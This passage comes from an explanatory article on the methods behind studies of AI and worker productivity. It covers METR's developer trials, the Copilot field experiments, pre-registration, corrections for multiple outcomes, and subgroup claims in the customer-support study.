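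Misreported times probably did not produce the slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, AI increased completion time by 25% based on the length of the recordings and by 24% based on the developers' own reports. Any reporting errors by developers who thought AI was saving them time would also presumably have favoured AI.

The study may also have changed how developers used AI, which is harder to rule out. Several said that taking part sometimes led them to overuse it. Those who described themselves as experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, had a larger estimated slowdown than those who used it as normal, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. The estimate should include overuse that comes from over-optimism, because that wastes developers' time in their ordinary work too, but not overuse that happened because METR was watching.

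Researchers can sometimes hide the assignment when the AI is a feature that people never asked for. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows with many search results. (METR's developers may have seen some during no-AI tasks, since they could still use search engines.) The 1,065 US participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 396, Google Search stayed the same. For 374, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

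In a survey at the end, over 95% of participants in both the unchanged group and the hidden-summary group either had noticed no change or were unsure. Search Engine Journal reported that over 95% of the hidden-summary group detected no changes, which is slightly stronger than the paper's wording. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who were unsure and found no correct guesses about what the extension did.

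Expectations about AI are therefore unlikely to explain the main result. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they saw it and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. A revision in June put the reduction at 39.8%, according to the trade publication PPC Land. On searches without a summary, the two groups behaved alike. Both groups were also equally satisfied with Google, and these ratings are more informative than usual because hardly anyone knew that summaries were being hidden.

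Agarwal and Sen submitted their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the day before recruitment began. They listed four primary outcomes: clicks, time on the search page, scrolling, and time on the page people clicked through to. The April draft has results only for clicks, so readers can tell from the registration that the other three are still missing. METR's readers have no such list to check its results against.

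The change was obvious to people in the AI Mode group. Many uninstalled the extension or worked around it, and Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory. METR's second trial had a similar problem during recruitment, when developers who disliked the idea of working without AI refused to join.

### The second trial

METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some newer and smaller than those in the first trial. By then, many open-source developers had started using coding agents, AI tools that can carry out much of a task on their own. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

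| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned that people were sharing the 18% figure as a proven productivity gain. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, and they overlap so much that they provide little evidence that returning developers gained more than new ones.

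The change from +19% to −18% may reflect how people and tasks were selected, as well as half a year of progress in AI. The second figure covers ten people who agreed to come back for a third of their earlier pay and who chose which tasks to submit. METR thinks, mainly from conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

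METR reports that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. It attributes this mainly to their rising expectations of AI, and thinks that lower pay contributed. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

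After randomization, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference on 80 of them and cuts the time to one hour on the other 20. The table shows the average result of a perfectly randomized trial, depending on which tasks the developers submit.

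| Tasks submitted | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4 hours | 3.4 hours | −15% |
| 90, with half of the 20 withheld | 4 hours | 3.67 hours | −8% |
| 80, with all of the 20 withheld | 4 hours | 4 hours | 0% |

The coin flip is fair in all three cases, and each estimate is right for the tasks that developers submitted but wrong for their work as a whole. A larger trial would not correct this error. Withholding tasks can also reverse the sign of the estimate. If AI also made the 80 ordinary tasks take 10% longer, the estimate would be a 7% reduction in time in a trial of all 100 tasks, but a 10% increase in a trial of the 80.

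The same bias arises if the developers AI helps most refuse to take part at all. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility in the first paper. During recruitment, nobody mentioned being reluctant to work without AI, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another such study because they did not want to give up AI on half their tasks. The bias was probably smaller in early 2025, when the pay was three times as high and agents were less common. Still, the 19% slowdown applies only to developers who were willing to do half their tasks without AI.

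METR concludes that its later estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. This seems right for the missing people and tasks, but the other problems do not all make the benefit look smaller. If developers left out time spent waiting for an agent, AI looks faster than it was. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the conditions, so the same amount of time did not always produce the same result. METR judged these problems less severe.

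*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores how much the selection might matter. METR's data give an overall speedup of about 6%. The reanalysis gets about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and its author stresses that this is not a best guess. The result suggests how far selection could move the estimate, but the reanalysis cannot recover the times of tasks that nobody submitted.

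In *Vibe Coding* (August 2026), Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues compare METR's early slowdown with a 26% gain in completed tasks from company field experiments. They conjecture that AI helps with new code and helps less, or hurts, with mature code, but acknowledge that no study they reviewed was designed to test this. METR's second trial gives the idea no obvious support. Its new developers came from a range of projects, including less mature ones, yet had the smaller estimated gain. But selection in the trial was so strong that this result is hardly evidence against the idea either.

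### Redesigning the trial

A task that a developer never submits does not appear in a standard flow diagram. METR learned about the withheld tasks only because it asked. Researchers could ask developers to log every task they consider, mark the ones they withhold, and forecast the time for those as well. These forecasts would not reliably measure AI's benefit, since developers' forecasts in the first trial were so wrong. But Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down less on tasks where they expected it to save more time, so the forecasts could at least indicate whether the withheld tasks were unusual.

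METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but Becker and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments for using artificial tasks that reveal little about real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who object to doing half their work without AI are even less likely to agree to do all of it without AI. The trial could also no longer compare each developer's work with and without AI, and would need more people to detect the same effect.

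## The Copilot field experiments: many outcomes and what was registered

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, report the 26% gain in completed tasks that Michels and colleagues contrast with METR's early slowdown. They combined data from three experiments on GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot weeks or months before their colleagues.

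The developers were doing their ordinary jobs, so nobody could hold back an awkward task as METR's participants did. Measuring output was harder. All three companies kept their code on GitHub, so Cui and colleagues used its records. Their main outcome is the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review). They also counted commits (smaller sets of saved changes) and builds (attempts to compile the code), and calculated the share of builds that succeeded. The table gives the estimated effect of using Copilot, with standard errors in brackets.

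| Company | Developers analysed | Pull requests | Commits | Builds | Build success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% (12.9) | +18.3% (11.3) | +23.2% (14.2) | −1.3% (4.2) |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% (18.7) | −4.5% (21.9) | +92.4% (26.8) | −17.4% (7.1) |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% (42.6) | No data | No data | No data |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% (10.3) | +13.6% (10.0) | +38.4% (12.6) | −5.5% (3.6) |

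The combined estimate of 26.1% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%, which is about two standard errors either side. On pull requests, only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. Microsoft's developers had averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, so a 27% rise means roughly one more a month. Accenture's had averaged 0.13, so an 18% rise means about one more a year.

Cui and colleagues weighted the three estimates by their precision, which gives Microsoft 64% of the weight in the combined figure, Accenture 30% and the manufacturer 6%, although the manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers. The manufacturer's teams all got Copilot within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers who had it with those who didn't. The total number of developers therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled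 Work* kept the 26.08% when it appeared in *Management Science*, but added to its abstract that results vary across the experiments.

The 4,867 people are those who remained after exclusions. From Microsoft's original 1,746, the authors removed 208 who were not software developers, 16 who had switched organizations and one who already used Copilot. At Accenture they removed 49 people with no outcome data and four who had left the company. At the manufacturer they removed 24 who had started using Copilot before their invitation. They explain each step but don't report the numbers by arm, so a reader cannot tell whether the exclusions were balanced.

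### Being offered Copilot and using it

Only 8.5% of the AI arm at Microsoft signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%. In April, the company gave the control arm access too, earlier than planned, because people were asking for it. Ten people in the control arm already had access by then. By January 2024, 75.6% of the original AI arm and 64.0% of the control arm had tried Copilot.

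Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage adoption. Just over 60% of its AI arm adopted Copilot within five months, compared with one person in the control arm. By April 2024, after everyone had access, 69.4% of the AI arm and 24.4% of the control arm had adopted it. The manufacturer invited everyone in a random order, so it had no lasting control arm.

An intention-to-treat analysis of such a trial estimates the effect of offering Copilot. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers divide by the difference in take-up:

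effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using it in the AI arm − share using it in the control arm)

In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment, offering developers Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9%, with a standard error of 3.8. Cui and colleagues convert this to a 22.2% effect of use, with a standard error of 22.0, which implies that take-up differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points on average. Dividing by that difference makes both the effect and its standard error nearly six times as large, so the evidence that Copilot has any effect is as weak as before.

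Economists call this method instrumental variables, and it rests on assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee. The first is that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the tool. This is plausible at Microsoft, which only sent emails. At Accenture, a manager who urges the team to try Copilot might also motivate people to write more code, and that extra output would be wrongly counted as an effect of Copilot. The method also assumes that nobody responds to the offer by avoiding a tool they would otherwise have used, and that one developer's use does not change a colleague's output. The latter is questionable when colleagues review each other's code. Microsoft assigned 1,130 of its developers in whole teams, which reduces this problem, but assigned the other 616 individually.

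Even if all this holds, the result applies only to people who used Copilot because of the offer. Cui and colleagues say these may have been the people with the most to gain, or people who write little code and have time to read company email, but they cannot determine which. They also count people as users from their first use of Copilot onwards, even if they later stopped using it.

The paper also warns managers who want the effect of the offer that early take-up is a poor guide to take-up now. The distinction between offer and use matters less in other experiments. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave half of 444 professionals access to ChatGPT for a short writing task. In the AI arm, 81% used it, compared with 10–20% of the control arm. The AI arm finished 10 minutes sooner than the control arm, which averaged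 27 minutes. Dividing by the gap in use, which was at least 60 points, would raise the estimated time saved to at most 17 minutes. Noy and Zhang also had the control arm sign up for an unrelated text editor, so that the nuisance of creating an account was the same for everyone.

### One outcome, several estimates

Cui and colleagues kept the weeks after the control arms gained access in their analysis, and weighted each week according to how much take-up still differed between the arms. This weighting is reasonable, since a week in which both arms use Copilot equally provides no information about its effect, but whether the main result is statistically significant depends on it.

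| Analysis of pull requests | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of use, weighted (the headline) | +26.1% | 10.3 |
| The same, including an abandoned Accenture trial | +21.3% | 9.9 |
| Effect of use, unweighted | +18.7% | 15.1 |
| Effect of use, before the control arms had access (two companies) | +20.2% | 14.4 |
| Effect of the offer, same weeks and companies | +4.7% | 3.6 |
| Comparison of adopters with others, ignoring random assignment | +6.2% | 1.7 |

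The abandoned trial began at Accenture in April 2023, the month the company laid off 19,000 people, including 42% of the participants. Microsoft then stopped logging some of the data on Copilot use. For the 204 developers who kept their jobs, the estimated effect of Copilot was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues had a good reason to leave this trial out of their headline estimate, and they deserve credit for reporting its result and a combined estimate that includes it.

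The authors knew early on that the weighting mattered. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a preview of the project covering only Microsoft and Accenture, reported gains of 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture, depending on the specification. The estimates became statistically significant only when the authors gave more weight to periods when take-up differed. This doesn't make the weighting wrong, but if they had committed to it before seeing the data, a sceptic would have no reason to wonder what they would have done if the unweighted estimate had been the significant one.

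### Why ten tests are not like one

The Accenture results in the first table could support very different headlines. Developers built their code 92% more often, but they made slightly fewer commits and their build success rate fell by 17%. Someone could present the extra builds as a gain in activity, or cite the lower success rate to argue that Copilot had people compiling code by trial and error. Cui and colleagues mention the second reading themselves.

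If the AI has no effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of no false positives is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. Outcomes in real trials are rarely independent, because someone who makes more commits usually makes more pull requests too. The chance is then usually lower than 40%, though still above 5%. This is called outcome multiplicity, and the same problem arises when researchers test several subgroups or, in misuse research, several models.

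There are several ways to correct for it. The table below gives an example with five outcomes. The first column lists their P values from smallest to largest, and the other columns show the threshold that each method sets and whether the result passes.

| P value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100, passes | 0.0100, passes | 0.0100, passes |
| 0.011 | 0.0100, fails | 0.0125, passes | 0.0200, passes |
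| 0.020 | 0.0100, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.0300, passes |
| 0.035 | 0.0100, fails | Not tested | 0.0400, passes |
| 0.300 | 0.0100, fails | Not tested | 0.0500, fails |

Without a correction, four of the five results are significant. Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests and applies that threshold to every result, which leaves only one significant. Holm compares the smallest P value with 5% divided by five, the next with 5% divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first that fails, which leaves two significant. Both methods keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but Holm never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is easy to do in one's head.

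Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The threshold for each P value is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by 5%. The researcher finds the largest P value below its threshold and accepts that result and every one above it in the table. Four results pass here. The method suits a search for leads to follow up, where a few mistakes among many findings are tolerable, but it is less suitable when a single false claim would do serious harm.

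Cui and colleagues apply none of these corrections. Their estimates and standard errors give P values for the four combined outcomes of about 0.002 for builds, 0.011 for pull requests, 0.13 for the build success rate and 0.18 for commits. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, so builds and pull requests remain significant under all three methods. Including the abandoned Accenture trial raises the P value for pull requests to about 0.03, which is not significant under any of them. If they had named pull requests in advance as their only primary outcome, no correction would be necessary, and the result would be significant at the 5% level with or without the Accenture trial.

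For Microsoft, the paper also reports six proxies for code quality. The approval rate of pull requests rose by 9.9% (standard error 3.3), which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. None of the other five changed significantly at the 5% level. However, a developer has an approval rate only in weeks with at least one pull request. If Copilot changes which developers submit pull requests in a given week, the comparison is no longer between the randomized groups, however small the P value. The paper sensibly concludes that there was no evidence of worse code at Microsoft, which is a weaker claim than that the code improved.

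### Lines of code, and software that people use

Correcting for multiplicity does not help if researchers measured the wrong thing. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which Copilot cut the time for one programming task by 55.8%. The experiment randomized 95 developers, and 35 in each arm completed the task and the survey. A 55.8% cut in time more than doubles the number of such tasks per hour, so the gap between this result and the 26% from the field is wider than the two percentages suggest. Cui and colleagues say the gap likely arises because Copilot suits some tasks better than others and because developers spend only part of their working day on code.

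*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) extended this idea to the finished product. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to estimate how much output changed after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The figures are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, and the last column adds them up, as the paper does for its headline numbers.

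| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | +1,627.8% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | +178.6% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | +148.3% |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | +52.9% |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | Not estimated | +30.5% |

A researcher who had registered "commits" as the primary outcome would report that AI tools nearly tripled productivity, while one who had registered "releases" (packaged versions of the software) would report a gain of about 30% from the same developers and tools. Both would be following their plans. The study also found more new apps on four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

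Their explanation is that each stage of software production needs human effort as well as code. Reviewers have to read what the agent wrote, and somebody has to decide that a version is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, while at 1, enough of either could make up for any shortage of the other. At 0.25, even unlimited free code raises final output by only a limited amount, because the people at later stages become the bottleneck.

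Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter to a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, so this study is not a randomized trial. People may well pick up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this bias, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI. By their reading, a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with 23% more commits. Docker may be useful in its own right, but if the whole 23% were bias, a similar bias could explain more than half of the autocomplete effect on commits and much less of the 109% effect for agents.

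The drop from commits to releases is also partly a comparison between different people. The analysis measures change against each developer's earlier output, so it had to leave out anyone with no releases in the weeks before adoption. That left 3,522 of the 14,026 autocomplete users. An estimate of the effect on commits for those 3,522 alone would be useful.

Demirer and colleagues regard the Copilot trials as support for their method, since both found gains from autocomplete. The match is looser for individual outcomes. Their estimate of 36% for commits is slightly above the upper end of the trials' interval, which runs from about −6% to 33%, while their estimate of 11% for pull requests is inside the corresponding interval. The trials also found a larger gain in pull requests than in commits, the reverse of the pattern in the table, but their estimates are too noisy to be strong evidence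 against it.

### A registration dated after the results

Cui and colleagues state that nobody pre-registered the Copilot trials, because the companies ran them for business reasons and the researchers only analysed the data. Mert Demirer made the same point to MIT's Sloan School of Management. But two of the six authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

The trials were registered on 7 October 2024, ten months after the last one ended. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024), the registry entry, lists six primary outcomes and no secondary ones: pull requests, commits, builds, build success rate, accepted suggestions and the share of developers using Copilot. It gives the "planned number of observations" as 4,869, two more than in the final analysis. The intervention dates, September 2022 to May 2023, roughly match the trial at Microsoft but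 not those at the other two companies. The fields for ethics approval and for the smallest effect the trials could detect are empty.

A registry entry this late makes the trials easier to find, but it does not show that pull requests were the main outcome from the start. Listing six primary outcomes would also fail to identify a single main one. The table lists the study alongside others on AI and work or everyday computer use.

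| Experiment | Registration | Primary outcome | Results reported | Departures from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Copilot | October 2024, after the trials | Six, listed afterwards | All six, plus six proxies for code quality | No earlier plan exists to compare |
| Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT for writing | Registry number in the paper, without a date | Productivity, which the text defines as earnings per minute | Time, grades, job satisfaction, self-efficacy, beliefs about AI and more | Readers have to look up the entry |
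| METR, early 2025 | None mentioned | Completion time, judging by the forecasts METR collected | Completion time, forecasts, code quality | No plan to compare |
| Agarwal and Sen, AI search summaries | The day before recruitment in 2026 | Four | One of the four in the April draft | Three still missing |

A correction for multiple outcomes would affect Noy and Zhang's main results least. The P values for time and grades both round to 0.000, so both effects would remain significant even if the threshold were divided by fifty. A correction could matter for their smaller findings, though one of these, the increase in self-efficacy (P = 0.060), isn't significant even without it. Their definition of productivity is a little odd, since they then present time and grades separately. Readers can follow what happened, but item 14 of CONSORT asks for outcomes to be defined in advance.

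Dell'Acqua and colleagues also pre-registered their 2023 experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Cui and colleagues summarise it as a productivity gain of 12% to 25% on 18 realistic tasks. The two figures measure different outcomes. The consultants finished about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster.

More recent researchers have tended to register their experiments shortly before starting them. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali registered several primary outcomes a few days before starting an experiment on professionals and AI models of different sizes. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (2025), Huang, Long and Pi submitted their registration five days before their trial on research writing began. A team at Ghent University submitted the registration for *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*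 (2026) on the day the intervention began, and named a single productivity index as the primary outcome.

An index combines several measures into one number, so it needs only one test and no correction for multiple testing. But a rise in the index may come from speed, quality or both, and a manager might value those very differently. Researchers also have to fix the weights beforehand, because otherwise they could choose weights after seeing the results, just as they could have chosen an outcome.

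METR has no entry, and all the other entries except Agarwal and Sen's are in the AEA RCT Registry, which the American Economic Association runs. The registry keeps a dated history of changes. In one entry on AI and learning, the history shows that the analysis plan went from private to public on 4 December 2024. Readers can therefore check how an entry was amended if they look at its history as well as the latest version.

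### How binding should a plan be?

Economists have debated whether to specify outcomes in advance since well before ChatGPT. A much-cited argument in favour comes from *Reshaping Institutions*, a 2012 study of a development programme in Sierra Leone by Casey, Glennerster and Miguel. They had written down their hypotheses and outcomes beforehand, and showed that by choosing among the outcomes afterwards, they could have presented the programme as either strengthening or weakening local institutions. Choosing among Accenture's four Copilot outcomes after seeing the results would allow similarly conflicting accounts.

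Coffman and Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside*, are less enthusiastic and argue that replication is often a better protection. A second team that repeats the experiment has only one hypothesis to test, whatever the first team tried. Replication works well for a cheap online experiment like Noy and Zhang's, but badly for a company that can withhold a new tool from half its staff only once. In AI, the tool will also have changed by the second attempt.

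Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020, *In Praise of Moderation*) take a middle position. They worry that a strict rule would discourage field experiments, where events often disrupt the plan, and would lead researchers to leave unexpected findings unreported. They think that filling in the registry's fields is usually enough, and suggest publishing the planned results in a short separate report so that the paper itself can be exploratory. However, they think a more detailed plan may be worthwhile when a party to the study has a vested interest.

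The Copilot trials fit both halves of this argument. No one writing a plan in August 2022 would have foreseen the layoffs at Accenture, or that developers in Microsoft's control arm would demand access within months. A rigid plan that limited the analysis to the original trial period would have excluded useful data. But the product's owner took part in the trials and employed two of the authors, and Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues want more detail in such cases. Before analyzing the data, the authors could have written a page naming pull requests as the primary outcome and stating how they would treat weeks after the control arm gained access. That would have taken an afternoon and removed the grounds for suspicion about the weighting.

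### The paper MIT disowned

In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student who had since left. The paper described a large, unnamed company introducing an AI tool to teams of its materials scientists in random order, and reported large gains in discoveries and patents. Prominent economists had praised it. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the evidence from its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what the review found.

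Pre-registration would offer limited protection in a case like this. A dated plan lets readers see whether an author switched outcomes, but not whether the data are real or a trial took place. An author with unreliable data could register a plan and report results that match it. Publication in the registry also doesn't guarantee that an entry is accurate, since Peng's entry went public with its ethics fields blank and an end date that was wrong for two of the three companies.

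When a paper names the company that supplied its data, anyone can ask the company whether it ran the experiment, and staff there can notice if the description is wrong. This doesn't protect against mistakes in the analysis, or against a company that likes the result too much to question it. Other researchers need the data to check for those problems, and Peng's entry lists none as publicly available.

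The Copilot paper names Microsoft and Accenture, and its acknowledgements list employees who helped with the data. Only the manufacturer is anonymous. Readers who prefer not to rely on a company they can't contact can use the published standard errors to recompute the combined estimate without it. The gain in pull requests then falls from 26% to 24%, with a standard error of 10.6 percentage points.

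## The customer-support study and the claim that AI helps less-skilled workers most

An employer cannot tell from an average, such as the 26% from the Copilot trials, which workers gain. A popular view is that less-skilled workers gain most, which Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, calls the "great equalizer" narrative. Danielle Li, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that generative AI "seems to be able to decrease inequality in productivity". The best-known evidence for this view is a study she co-wrote, although it was not a randomized trial. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a large software company introduced an AI assistant.

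The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that an agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on customer-support chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The developer therefore designed it partly to pass on the best agents' habits, which matters for interpreting the finding that the weakest agents gained most.

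### A rollout that managers scheduled

Agents got the assistant after a three-hour training session, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the sessions and the budget covered a limited number of agents, so some people on a team had the AI months before their colleagues. Local managers decided who went when. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in output after getting the AI with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it:

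output = agent's usual level + month effect + experience effect + β × AI + error

AI is 1 once the agent has access and 0 before, and β is the estimated effect. The main outcome was the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. Access to AI raised it by 0.30 from an average of 1.97, or 15%. Without the adjustments for the individual agent and for experience, the estimate is 24%. Managers seem to have favoured stronger agents, since those who later got the AI were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The model adjusts for lasting differences like this one, but not for managers picking agents who are just starting to improve.

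Four newer statistical methods for staggered rollouts give effects from 0.22 to 0.58 problems an hour, or 11% to 29%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as similar. All four show a rise in output, but the largest estimate is more than twice the smallest. The main result covers only 2,163 agents, fewer than the headline number, because some subcontractors did not consistently record whether agents had solved the problem.

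The company had run a randomized pilot in August 2020 with about 50 agents. The researchers knew which 22 agents received the AI but could not find out who was in the control arm, so they compared the 22 with all the agents who didn't have the AI. They estimated a gain of 0.20 problems resolved an hour, with a standard error of 0.085. This was no longer a randomized comparison, though it could have been if the researchers had had the names of the roughly 25 control agents.

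### Gains by skill and by time in the job

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking agents against others at the same employer on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. They averaged the ranks over three months and divided agents into fifths by their position just before they got the AI. They also grouped agents by time in the job. The table gives the estimated change in problems resolved per hour, with standard errors in brackets.

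| Skill before AI | Change | Time in the job before AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.53 (0.05) | Under 1 month | +0.71 (0.07) |
| Second fifth | +0.32 (0.06) | 1 to 2 months | +0.39 (0.04) |
| Middle fifth | +0.30 (0.04) | 3 to 6 months | +0.36 (0.07) |
| Fourth fifth | +0.26 (0.06) | 7 to 12 months | +0.34 (0.05) |
| Highest fifth | +0.02 (0.07) | Over 12 months | +0.03 (0.06) |

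The gain for the lowest fifth is 36%. The figure is 34% in the 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and 30% in the introduction to a later draft. The three middle groups barely differ in either half of the table, so the claim depends on the highest and lowest fifths. Their estimates differ by 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.08 if the two are independent. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and any doubt has to be about bias.

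Weaker agents may have gained because they picked up the style of stronger ones. Once agents had the AI, the similarity between the chats of the most and least skilled rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because customers also change what they ask about.

The customer-support study also used the assistant's outages as an unplanned test of how agents worked without it. During outages, agents with several weeks of AI use still finished chats faster than they had before the AI was introduced, which suggests they may have learned from it. This is weak evidence, however, because the estimates vary a lot from week to week. Agents were also already speeding up before the AI was introduced. In the same analysis, chats were one to two minutes shorter just before its introduction than several weeks earlier.

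### What a subgroup claim needs

A claim that one group gains more than another is credible if the researchers defined the groups before anyone used the AI, tested the difference between them directly, and reported how many ways of dividing people they tried. The skill groups above meet the first condition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided agents by how often they followed the AI's suggestions in their first month with it. Agents who followed it most resolved 0.43 more problems an hour, and those who followed it least resolved 0.21 more. Following the AI may raise output, but agents may also follow it more because it suits their work. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which arises because the groups depend on what agents did after they got the AI.

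The direct test is the interaction test, and it needs far more people than most trials recruit. Take a trial of N people, half in each arm, whose results have a standard deviation of σ. The standard errors are:

- 2σ/√N for the average effect of AI.
- 2√2σ/√N for the effect within one of two equal skill groups, because each group has only half the people.
- 4σ/√N for the difference between the two groups' effects, because it combines the uncertainty of both.

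The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

Suppose 400 people do a task, their times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and AI saves 2.8 minutes on average. The trial has about 80% power to detect that saving. If novices save 4.2 minutes and experts save 1.4, the difference between them is also 2.8 minutes, but the trial has only about 29% power to detect it. Reaching 80% would take 1,600 people. If novices save 3.5 minutes and experts save 2.1, the difference is 1.4 minutes, and reaching 80% power would take 6,400 people.

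Testing each group separately would hide this weakness. If the estimates from the 400 people were exactly 4.2 minutes for novices and 1.4 minutes for experts, the novices' result would be significant (P = 0.003) and the experts' would not (P = 0.32), but the interaction test would give P = 0.16.

### Randomized experiments in which the less skilled gained more

Noy and Zhang report an interaction test in their writing experiment, with skill measured by the grade on a first task. Participants completed that task before the AI arm got ChatGPT and a second task afterwards. Professionals who did not know which arm each participant was in graded both tasks from 1 to 7. In the control arm, each extra point on the first task predicted 0.41 of a point more on the second. In the AI arm, it predicted about 0.14 of a point more. The estimated difference is −0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from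 −0.41 to −0.14.

People with low initial grades gained one to two points from ChatGPT, while people with high initial grades scored about the same as before. Both groups saved about 10 minutes, so the less skilled improved more in quality but didn't save more time.

The way people used ChatGPT probably explains much of this. A third of the AI arm reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% edited it, but were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Users' grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. Weak and strong writers were largely submitting text written by ChatGPT, which narrows the gap between their grades whether or not anyone's writing improves.

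Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured skill by performance on an assessment task in their experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. With AI, consultants below the average improved by 43% and those above it by 17%. These percentages compare each consultant's score with their own earlier score, so they do not use the control arm.

Cui and colleagues also report that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Their trials were too small to measure the difference in gains well. If the developers were split into two equally informative halves, the difference between the halves in Copilot's effect on pull requests would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points. It would have to exceed 40 points to be significant at the 5% level, which is far more than the average effect.

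### Kenyan entrepreneurs, and other results that do not fit

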